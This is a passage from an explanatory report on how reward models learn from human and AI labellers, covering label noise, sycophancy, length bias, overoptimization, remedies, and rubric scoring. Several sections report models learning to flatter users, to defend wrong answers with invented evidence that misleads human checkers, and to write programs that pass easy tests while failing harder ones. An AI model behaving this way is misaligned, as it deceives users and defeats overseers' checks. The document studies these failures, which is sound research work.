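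In the next stage, the small models compared pairs of the larger models' answers, and Ye and colleagues trained the larger models on these choices. This improved the answers little or not at all, and in some cases made them worse. The same training worked when they replaced the small model's choices with those of a checker that had the right answers. They attribute the failure to overoptimization. When training changed the model a lot, it learned the mistakes in the comparisons, and when training changed it only a little, it kept the mistakes from the first stage.

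Ye and colleagues had more success using the same comparisons to improve the examples. For each example, the supervisor chose between the existing answer and a new one from the larger model. In each round, they replaced up to 15% of the examples with new answers that the supervisor preferred, then retrained the larger model from scratch. In all four pairings, this worked better than training directly on the comparisons. The method requires only that the supervisor choose the better answer more than half the time.

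The experiment is limited as evidence about reward models because Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the AI system itself without building a separate reward model. They say that others should check whether the result holds when a separate one is used.

Ye and colleagues also ran a version with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. In more than 20% of the comparisons between a person's answer and a model's, the workers chose the model's with at least moderate confidence. One worker had explained "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, but the model, trained on answers like this, described the machine-learning method correctly. Training on the workers' comparisons improved the model at first, but then progress stalled. They think that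 comparing such answers is fairly easy even in a hurry.

The human version comes closest to testing whether a model can surpass the people who trained it, but it tested a model that writes answers, and those answers were judged by the preferences of people or another AI system. A direct test would follow Goldberg's design. Labellers would choose between answers to problems with verified solutions, such as mathematics or programming tasks. Researchers would train a reward model on some of these choices, then compare its accuracy on the remaining problems with that of single labellers and of the majority of several. They would also have to test the same network before training it on any labels, because a language model may already judge mathematics better than the labellers do.

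AI judges, language models that give verdicts on answers, offer a partial substitute. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained a small AI judge with the help of a larger teacher model. When the researchers combined five of the small judge's verdicts on each answer, it was right 73.5% to 73.8% of the time, depending on the training method, averaged over several benchmarks. A single verdict from the teacher was right 71.7% of the time. Some or all of the difference may come from combining verdicts, which the researchers didn't do for the teacher.

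### When labellers disagree for good reasons

These calculations all assume that each pair of answers has one true preference and that any label departing from it is a mistake. But people also disagree because they want different things. In an example Pan and colleagues give in *CleanRM*, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. They acknowledge that neither quality is always more important, yet they treat practical help as the true preference and labels for the sympathetic answer as noise.

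Software for finding bad labels has the same problem, because a labeller who consistently prefers sympathy could look as suspicious as one who wasn't paying attention. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels in five well-known datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, two large sets of human judgments, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong.

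A low rate of flagged labels does not guarantee quality either. Wang and colleagues report that language models trained on HH-RLHF or HelpSteer got no more than 60% right on a hard set of chat comparisons, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 got more than 80%.

The preparation of HelpSteer2 can remove minority preferences from the data because it keeps only the three most similar labels for each pair of answers. Suppose five people label a pair 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favor the second answer. The three most similar labels are 3, 2 and 2, so the pair enters the training set with a label of 2. This is a clear preference for the second answer, even though two of the five people preferred the first, one of them strongly.

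Disagreement between users and random error can produce the same reward model scores, even if the training data keep every label. Suppose 60% of users want practical help, 40% want sympathy, and each of them is perfectly consistent. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of .41 in favour of practical help. It would fit the same difference if everyone wanted practical help but chose the wrong answer 40% of the time. An AI system that always gives practical help would satisfy everyone in the second case, but in the first it would give 40% of its users the answer they like less every time they ask.

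A single score doesn't reliably follow the majority either. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 100% |

At the best fit, each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, so the scores rank the answers by total wins. On average, each labeller gives B 1.4 wins, A 1.2 and C 0.4. The reward model therefore scores B highest and predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B. If the developer had not included C, the reward model would have scored A highest. Which group's preference the model follows can thus depend on which other answers are in the data.

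Disagreement can also come from differences in knowledge. Suppose four in five labellers are laypeople who choose a fluent but mistaken answer 70% of the time, and one in five is an expert who chooses it only 5% of the time. Then .8 × .7 + .2 × .05, or 57%, of the labels favour the mistaken answer, so the reward model scores it higher. More labels from the same mix of people would not correct the error. This reward model is more accurate than a typical layperson on questions where laypeople are usually right, but less accurate than an expert on questions like this one, and its scores don't distinguish the two kinds of question.

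A developer can tell slips from real differences by having the same people label the same pairs twice, as Hoffman did with his two judges, since real differences should recur. A cheaper check is to record who gave each label and look for labellers who depart from the majority in the same direction on many pairs. This requires many labels from each person, so it works poorly when many people have each labelled only a few pairs.

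## What happens to labellers' shared errors when a system is trained against the reward model?

Training a system against a reward model can enlarge the errors that labellers share. If labellers lean slightly towards long or agreeable answers, the reward model scores such answers slightly higher, and training makes the system produce more and more of them, even where they are worse. In judgmental bootstrapping, the model of the judge repeats the judge's mistakes at their original size, because it only ranks cases that already exist.

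### Which errors labellers share

The most studied error that labellers share is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers call the resulting behaviour in AI systems sycophancy. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 mark how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a weighted sum of the features to the labellers' choices, much as Goldberg had fitted test scores to his clinicians' ratings.

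The weighted sum correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

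Preferring the answer that agrees with the user is an error only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

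| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, told to imagine that the requests were their own | Visitors to a website, comparing answers to their own questions | People in five countries, in a project on differences in values |
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
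| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is reasonable, since it is strong where the user is right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where visitors often preferred an answer that endorsed a mistaken view of a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that reasonable labels can do harm, because a reward model trained on a dataset where most claims are valid may learn that agreement is good in general. They analysed the labels but did not train a model on them, so they did not test how often this happens.

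Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that labelling error is largest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because people favour answers that match their own misconceptions. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this conjecture, but the two datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

Labellers also share a preference for longer answers, and reward models learn it strongly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on 40,000 comparisons and tested it on pairs in which the worse answer had been deliberately made longer and better formatted. Its scores correlated .488 with length, and it ranked only 33.6% of the pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. It did much better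 on pairs without this manipulation.

Some of this error may come from the reward model rather than the labellers. Longer answers are often more informative, so labellers who choose them may be choosing well. But the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of information, and then reward it even where the extra words add nothing.

The evidence on confident tone is older and more scattered. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites separate studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long. It attributes this to people taking shortcuts when a task is demanding, and a labeller with three minutes per answer has little choice but to take them.

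### Ranking outputs and maximizing a score

Goldberg's and Dawes's formulas ranked patients and applicants whose cues were already fixed, so a low score did not change a patient's test profile. But a reward model's scores determine which outputs the system produces. In the simplest method, called best-of-n, the system writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

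A small example shows how much this changes. Let *x* be an output's quality and *z* a feature that labellers like but that adds nothing to quality, such as polish. The labellers' score is *x* + 0.3*z*. Among ordinary outputs, *x* and *z* are independent and have the same variance, so the score correlates with quality at

1/√(1 + 0.3²) = .96.

This is far better than any validity in the psychological studies of real decisions. If a department used such a score to admit the top tenth of applicants, it would get 96% of the benefit of choosing by quality itself, assuming normal distributions.

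Now suppose the system chooses *x* and *z* itself. Its capacity is limited, and polish takes much less of it than quality does, so its options are the points where *x*² + 0.05*z*² = 1. A system that puts all its capacity into quality reaches *x* = 1. Moving along the curve from there gives the following values.

| Polish (*z*) | Quality (*x*) | Score (*x* + 0.3*z*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
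| 1 | .97 | 1.27 |
| 2 | .89 | 1.49 |
| 3 | .74 | 1.64 |
| 3.59 | .60 | 1.67 |

The last row shows the maximum score. At that point, a little extra capacity raises the score equally whether the system uses it for quality or for polish, so 1/(2*x*) = 0.3/(0.1*z*), or *z* = 6*x*. Putting this into the constraint gives 2.8*x*² = 1, so *x* is .60. The score has risen by two thirds and quality has fallen by two fifths, but a developer watching only the score would see steady progress.

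In general, if the score gives polish a weight of *w* and polish takes *c* times as much effort as quality, maximizing the score yields a quality of 1/√(1 + *w*²/*c*). If both took the same effort (*c* = 1), quality would be .96, the same as the correlation. Halving the labellers' error to *w* = .15 while keeping polish easy to produce gives .83. The damage therefore comes from a mistaken weight on a feature that is easy to produce, and length, praise and a confident tone are all easy for a language model to produce.

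The flat maximum makes mistaken weights nearly harmless when a formula ranks a fixed pool of cases, but only if the cues vary within their usual range. That condition fails here, since the best-scoring output in the example has six times as much polish as quality. A developer who tested the score on ordinary outputs would find the correlation of .96 and miss the problem. Labellers' random slips are less dangerous because they aren't tied to any feature that the system could increase.

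### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Shapira and colleagues analyse the same process for agreement. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a system against a reward model, in an idealised form in which the developer rewards high scores and penalises the system for moving away from its starting point. The best solution then has a simple form:

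new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β·r),

where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimization. A high β means that the developer cares a lot about the score and little about how far the system moves.

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the system initially agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 80%. When labellers compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, 60% choose the agreeing one. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the agreeing answer therefore scores .41 higher, and the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of β.

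| Strength of optimization (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Moderate optimization brings the system close to the labellers' 60%, but strong optimization pushes it well past that. If 60% of labellers chose the correction instead, the same process would reduce the error, with agreement falling from 20% to about 3% at β = 5. The effect also depends on how often the system agrees before optimization, because if it almost never does, there is little to amplify.

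This example treats all agreeing answers as equally good. If their scores vary, a few unusually persuasive ones with very high scores can dominate once β is large, even if correction is preferred on average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also starts from the idea that labellers' bias passes into the reward model and grows during optimization, but it looks at a source of bias other than agreement.

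Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

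They then applied best-of-n to a language model. As n increased, the share of agreeing answers grew on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and shrank on the rest. A version of the language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. The direction of the reward model's error therefore predicted the direction of the change in behaviour, as the theory predicts. But the reward model scored the correction higher on most questions, so whether optimization makes a system more sycophantic overall depends on the questions and on how large the gaps in reward are.

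### Answers that look right

Labellers can also all fail to notice that an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions and the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, released in 2023. They compared corrections of the user's mistake with a persuasive answer that agreed with it, the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time.

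Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair, and they made similar mistakes. They tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More labels of this kind would therefore improve the reward model least on the questions where it is weakest.

The effect of optimizing against this reward model was mixed. When a system instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the answer the reward model chose was still sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth. Two kinds of sycophancy declined in an ordinary best-of-32 test, but one of them increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, as did a third kind. The system was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so labellers' comparisons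 can't be the only cause.

Wen and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning affects the people who check a model's answers. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, and asked people to judge each model's output from before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer. Ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

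| | Stories, reward model trained on ratings of such answers | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. Among questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The trained system defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Wen and colleagues used no reward model for the programs. The students had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the system for passing the two easiest tests. It learned to write programs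 that passed those tests and failed harder ones.

These results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that neither reward model for the story questions was given the story. The system was given only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models couldn't check the answers, so they could only reward how convincing they sounded, and the system usually couldn't find the right answer, so it could only learn to sound more convincing.

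Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. With the newer language model and the shortened stories, the system learned little but did not become less accurate. They did not repeat the study with people or rerun the programming task, where the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

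The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people, but it does usefully show an extreme case, in which neither the system nor the reward model has access to the facts. Labellers are in a similar position when they judge answers on subjects they don't know and can't look up.

### How far optimization can go

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights and treating its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the language model's gold score.

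The gold score rose at first and later fell. They expressed this as a function of *d*, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gain in gold score was

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to the strength of optimization above). For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point ends up where the system began. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain disappears. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

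Random error in the scores can't explain a decline like this. If a score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a higher score always implies higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. In the worked example, each extra point of score among ordinary outputs corresponds to about 0.92 points of expected quality. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike any in the training data, where features that used to accompany quality no longer do. They had seen systems in similar experiments produce very long answers when a short one would have been better.

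*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds a limit that depends on the number of comparisons. In its theoretical model, the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among ordinary answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), more optimization can't bring any more quality and increases the risk of overoptimization. For best-of-n, *K* is approximately log *n* − 1, so the number of answers to choose from should grow only in proportion to the number of comparisons.

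Adding comparisons helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √log *M* only from 2.5 to 3.6. The run in which about a third of the labels were wrong followed the same curve.

This is good news about random errors, but neither study measures the effect of shared ones, because both treat the gold model as right by definition. They measure only how far the reward model departs from its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimization can also come from the difference between the labels and what people actually want, which their design doesn't capture. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If labellers share a preference for length, real quality could start to fall while the gold score is still rising.

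The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same decline in methods like DPO, which train the system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey treats padding, flattery and invented reasoning as strategies that work together to raise the score without raising quality.

### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is to penalise the system for moving away from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues added such a penalty to reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it. The penalty only made the system stop sooner. This avoids the decline in gold score, but a developer could get the same result by ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on the settings they used.

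Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In Duan and colleagues' tests with 40,000 comparisons, an ensemble ranked pairs correctly 0.7 to 2 percentage points more often than a single reward model on four benchmarks. With 400,000 comparisons, it did better on three of them and worse on the fourth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites research that found ensembles can also reduce overoptimization. But like a composite judge, an ensemble keeps the errors its members share, and reward models trained on the same labels will all have learned the labellers' shared preferences.

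Duan and colleagues tried to remove such preferences from the reward model itself. Their model describes each answer by a small number of active features and shrinks most features' weights towards zero, which is meant to discard superficial ones. The correlation between score and length fell from .488 to .123, although the training did not single out length. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, two experts preferred the system trained against this reward model 51% of the time and the original system 31% of the time. This shows an improvement over the original system, but leaves open whether training against an ordinary reward model would have done as well. On eight standard tests of ability, each of the two systems they trained got better at five and worse at three.

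A more targeted approach is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty returns agreement to its starting rate while changing the trained system as little as possible. In the example with 20% agreement, the penalty would be .41, the amount the labellers' preference had added to the score. They didn't test this, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false. It also can't make the system less sycophantic than it was at the start, and the system may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

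Developers can also collect new labels during training, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of answers the system has started to produce. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into *k* rounds with a new reward model in each would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. New labels correct a reward model that predicts its labellers' judgments wrongly. But if the labellers themselves overvalue polish, they will overvalue it in the new answers too, and every new reward model will learn the same mistaken weight.

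Changing the labels addresses shared errors closer to their source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative set of labellers and rebalancing the data so that agreeing with users isn't preferred most often where they need correcting. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that this could work, but nobody has yet trained a system on such data. Sharma and colleagues found a simple partial fix. When they placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the reward model scored, its choices became less sycophantic. This suggests that the network had information about truth that its usual scores did not fully reflect.

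### When AI judges replace labellers

Developers increasingly replace labellers with AI judges because the judges are cheaper and faster. An AI judge may draw on more knowledge than a labeller, but if one judge scores every answer, any error it makes is a shared error, as with the admissions program at St George's.

A judge's instructions can introduce such an error by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, a large language model, to write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also had a rule favouring the opposite of each quality, and trained copies of a small language model against an AI judge that used one rule or the other.

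| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the rule favoured the quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

After 1,000 steps, each of the 20 rules that favoured a quality had produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, on average 39.9% against 36.9%. The gap was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect. With 20 random qualities, some rules produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites and others produced less, so the experiment shows how the error can arise and grow, but not how common it is.

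AI judges also tend to favour their own output. A reward model trained on their judgments could score writing in the judge's style above better writing, and combining several judgments from the same judge would not remove the preference.

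## Should people judge the parts and leave the combining to a formula?

People should usually judge the parts and let a formula combine them, provided they can name the parts and score each one separately. In studies of cancer prognosis and hiring, formulas that combined experts' ratings of separate features predicted outcomes better than the same experts' overall verdicts. An overall judgment can still improve the prediction if the expert makes it after rating the parts and the formula counts it as one more rating. AI developers have begun to score outputs against written criteria in a similar way, but there is much less evidence that this works better than asking people which output they prefer.

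### Choosing, coding and combining

Dawes divided the work of prediction between people and formulas. People choose the cues and code them, which means turning what they see in a case into values. The formula then combines the values. Dawes compared people's role to that of a chess grandmaster, who considers no more moves than a weaker expert but knows which ones to look at.

Coding includes giving each cue a clear direction. A patient's temperature can be too high or too low, so no single weight suits it. A doctor who knows this can instead record how far the temperature is from normal. A weighted sum can use that number because a larger value is always worse.

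The best-known evidence for this division of labour is Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease. Pathologists rated nine features of slides from 193 patients, all of whom died, and also gave overall ratings. A formula combining the feature ratings modestly predicted how long patients survived. The overall ratings did not, and some of their correlations with survival had the wrong sign. The pathologists had seen something useful in the slides that their overall ratings did not reflect.

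Einhorn fitted his formulas to survival times, which gave them an advantage. His study shows that the nine ratings contained information about survival, but it doesn't show that simply adding them up would have been enough. The hiring data that Yu and Kuncel analysed let us test a simple sum. The sum of the consulting psychologists' seven ratings of each candidate predicted job performance about twice as well as their overall ratings did at the retailer, and about equally well at the financial company.

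The psychologists also knew the candidates' test results and had met them in person, while the sum contained only the seven ratings. Yu and Kuncel quote Silzer and Jeanneret, who credit expert assessors with seeing larger patterns in behaviour and relating them to the job. In these data, whatever the psychologists added to their own seven ratings left their accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

The line between coding and combining is not sharp. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a "gestalt characteristic", an impression of the whole case, should count as a cue or as a combination someone has already made mentally. A leadership rating raises the same question, since it sums up many things a psychologist saw over a day of exercises. People asked to judge only the parts therefore still do some combining, but less of it.

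### A bullet for Denver

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. This left officials judging ballistics and ballistics experts judging policy, and both did so poorly.

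Kenneth Hammond, who had brought the lens model into clinical psychology, and Leonard Adelman separated the two questions. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and arrived at three dimensions: how likely it was to stop someone from returning fire, to cause serious injury, and to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each dimension. The policymakers could not agree on how much each dimension mattered, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one, and was less likely to cause injury than either the standard one or the one the police chief had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

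The separate ratings were a large part of why this worked. People in the dispute had treated stopping power and deadliness as a single quality, but the ratings showed that they depend on different things. Stopping power depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, and serious injury mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrates. Someone who rated each bullet only as better or worse overall could easily have missed this.

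The weights mattered less, because any sensible weights would have led to one of eight bullets. Dawes points out that every other bullet was worse than one of these eight on either stopping power or risk of harm, and no better on the other. Among the eight, though, more stopping power always came with more risk of harm, so the choice between them did depend on the weights.

The effect of equal weights also depended on how finely the policymakers divided their aims into dimensions. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving each of the three dimensions a third of the weight gave about two thirds to avoiding harm and one third to stopping power. That may be a good balance, but if the policymakers had treated all harm as one dimension, the same rule would have given each aim half.

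The evidence that the new bullet was better is the same expert ratings that went into the formula, so there is no independent check on the choice. The case shows that separating facts from values can settle a dispute, but not how the bullet performed in shootings.

### Scoring interviews one trait at a time

Hiring offers better evidence because employers can check their predictions against later performance. In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues call it a robust finding that combining information mechanically works at least as well as combining it holistically. They add that practitioners seldom use the mechanical method.

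Kahneman tried this approach in 1956, as a young officer in the Israeli army. The army's interviewers talked freely with recruits and gave each an overall rating, which was almost useless for predicting how the recruit would do. By his account, quoted in *Daniel Kahneman on Conducting Better Interviews* (Batista, 2021), Kahneman chose six traits, including sociability, punctuality and sense of duty, and wrote factual questions about each recruit's ordinary life. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before asking about the next.

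The order matters because of the halo effect, in which a first impression influences later judgments. Suppose each of the six scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a general impression shifts all six by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The impression accounts for 20% of the error variance in one score (0.25 out of 1.25). Averaging the six scores cuts the variance of the independent errors to a sixth, or 0.17, but leaves the impression's 0.25 unchanged, so the impression now accounts for 60% of the remaining error variance. Averaging therefore works much better if the person scoring the parts hasn't already formed a view of the whole.

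The interviewers disliked reading out standard questions and recording the answers, so Kahneman let them end each interview by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving a final score from 1 to 5. The sum of the six earlier scores was much more accurate than the old overall ratings. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score was just as accurate as the sum. He then set a formula that gave the two equal weight.

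This is Kahneman's recollection, without validities or sample sizes. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) offers firmer support, using a large database of structured interviews and an outcome measured later. Combining the interviewers' separate ratings by formula was more accurate than their overall judgment, and using both was the most accurate. The results for Israeli conscripts in Armstrong's review are consistent with this, because the interviewers' overall ratings contained valid information that a weighted sum of the six cues did not capture.

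An equally accurate second prediction helps only if it differs from the first. If the sum and the overall judgment each have a validity of *v* and correlate *r* with each other, averaging them after standardising gives a validity of

*v* × √(2/(1 + *r*)).

| Correlation between the sum and the overall judgment | Validity of each alone | Validity of their average |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .30 | .35 |
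| .7 | .30 | .33 |
| .9 | .30 | .31 |
| 1.0 | .30 | .30 |

The six trait scores and the final score that the interviewers gave with their eyes closed did best together, which implies that the interviewers had noticed something the six traits left out. If the final score had only repeated the other six, the correlation would have been close to 1 and the final score would have added nothing.

### Written criteria for AI outputs

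When labellers compare two AI outputs as wholes, they combine their judgments of the parts in their heads. A rubric separates the judging from the combining. It lists criteria with points attached, and an output's score is the total for the criteria it meets.

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to test how well language models answer questions about health. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria and gave each a value between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the answer's total points, including deductions, divided by the maximum it could have earned.

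Physicians therefore choose the criteria and the weights, an AI judge codes the answers, and a formula combines the results. Dawes would call this an improper linear model, because the weights come from the physicians' intuition. OpenAI checked the coding by comparing GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on a subset of the criteria. The judge agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the coding, but it doesn't test whether patients would be better off with higher-scoring answers.

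The arithmetic can go wrong. Suppose someone writes that they have had crushing chest pain for an hour and asks whether they can wait until morning to see a doctor.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 10 | met | not met |
| Asks about other symptoms | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains the signs of a heart attack | 4 | not met | met |
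| Explains when aspirin is safe | 3 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met | met |
| Score | out of 24 | 12 (50%) | 14 (58%) |

The long answer gets the higher score, although it leaves out the only advice that matters. Almost anyone comparing the two answers as wholes would choose the short one. A weighted sum lets several small strengths make up for a fatal weakness, and raising the first criterion to 20 points would help only until someone added more small criteria. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, an article by Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in the business magazine MIT Sloan Management Review, offers companies a better solution, which is to treat the most important dimensions as make-or-break and evaluate them first. Here, an answer that failed the emergency criterion would score zero whatever else it contained.

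Rubrics also share a problem with the Denver bullet study. If three criteria with slightly different wording all reward mentioning warning signs, warning signs count three times. The physicians who write a rubric may not intend this, and nobody would notice it by looking at the points for any single criterion.

Developers have also used rubrics to train models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, on questions in medicine and science. Guided by a reference answer, a language model wrote criteria for each question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. To produce the reward, an AI judge either checked the criteria one by one and a formula added up the weighted results, or it read the whole list and gave a single overall score.

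The best rubric method raised the trained model's score on a sample of HealthBench by up to about 30%, relative to training with an AI judge that gave an overall score without any criteria. In that method, the judge read the list of criteria and then gave a single overall score. This goes against Dawes's advice, since the judge did the combining. One possible reason it worked best is that fixed weights don't suit every question, and a judge that sees the whole answer can recognise when an essential point is missing. The result is weak evidence about quality in general, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours a model trained to meet listed criteria. The experiment compared rubrics with overall scores from an AI judge, so it doesn't show whether rubrics are better than labellers' comparisons.

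### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

Like a reward model, a rubric that ranks existing answers well can still be a poor target for training, because training changes the answers. Each criterion is another way to earn points, and mentioning a topic is usually easier than dealing with it well. If most criteria reward including something and few penalise padding, training will favour long answers that touch on everything.

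The programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues is an extreme case of this. The two easy tests that earned the reward were in effect a rubric with two objective criteria, and both were correct because a good program would pass them. But the model learned to pass them with faulty programs, so passing was no longer an accurate sign of quality once the model was optimized for it.

A criterion can also be wrong in itself. Claude Opus wrote a rule for social harmony for Bhattacharjee and colleagues that rewarded answers for leaving users' factual mistakes uncorrected. A labeller reading one of these answers might have noticed that it endorsed a falsehood, but a judge applying the rule had to reward it.

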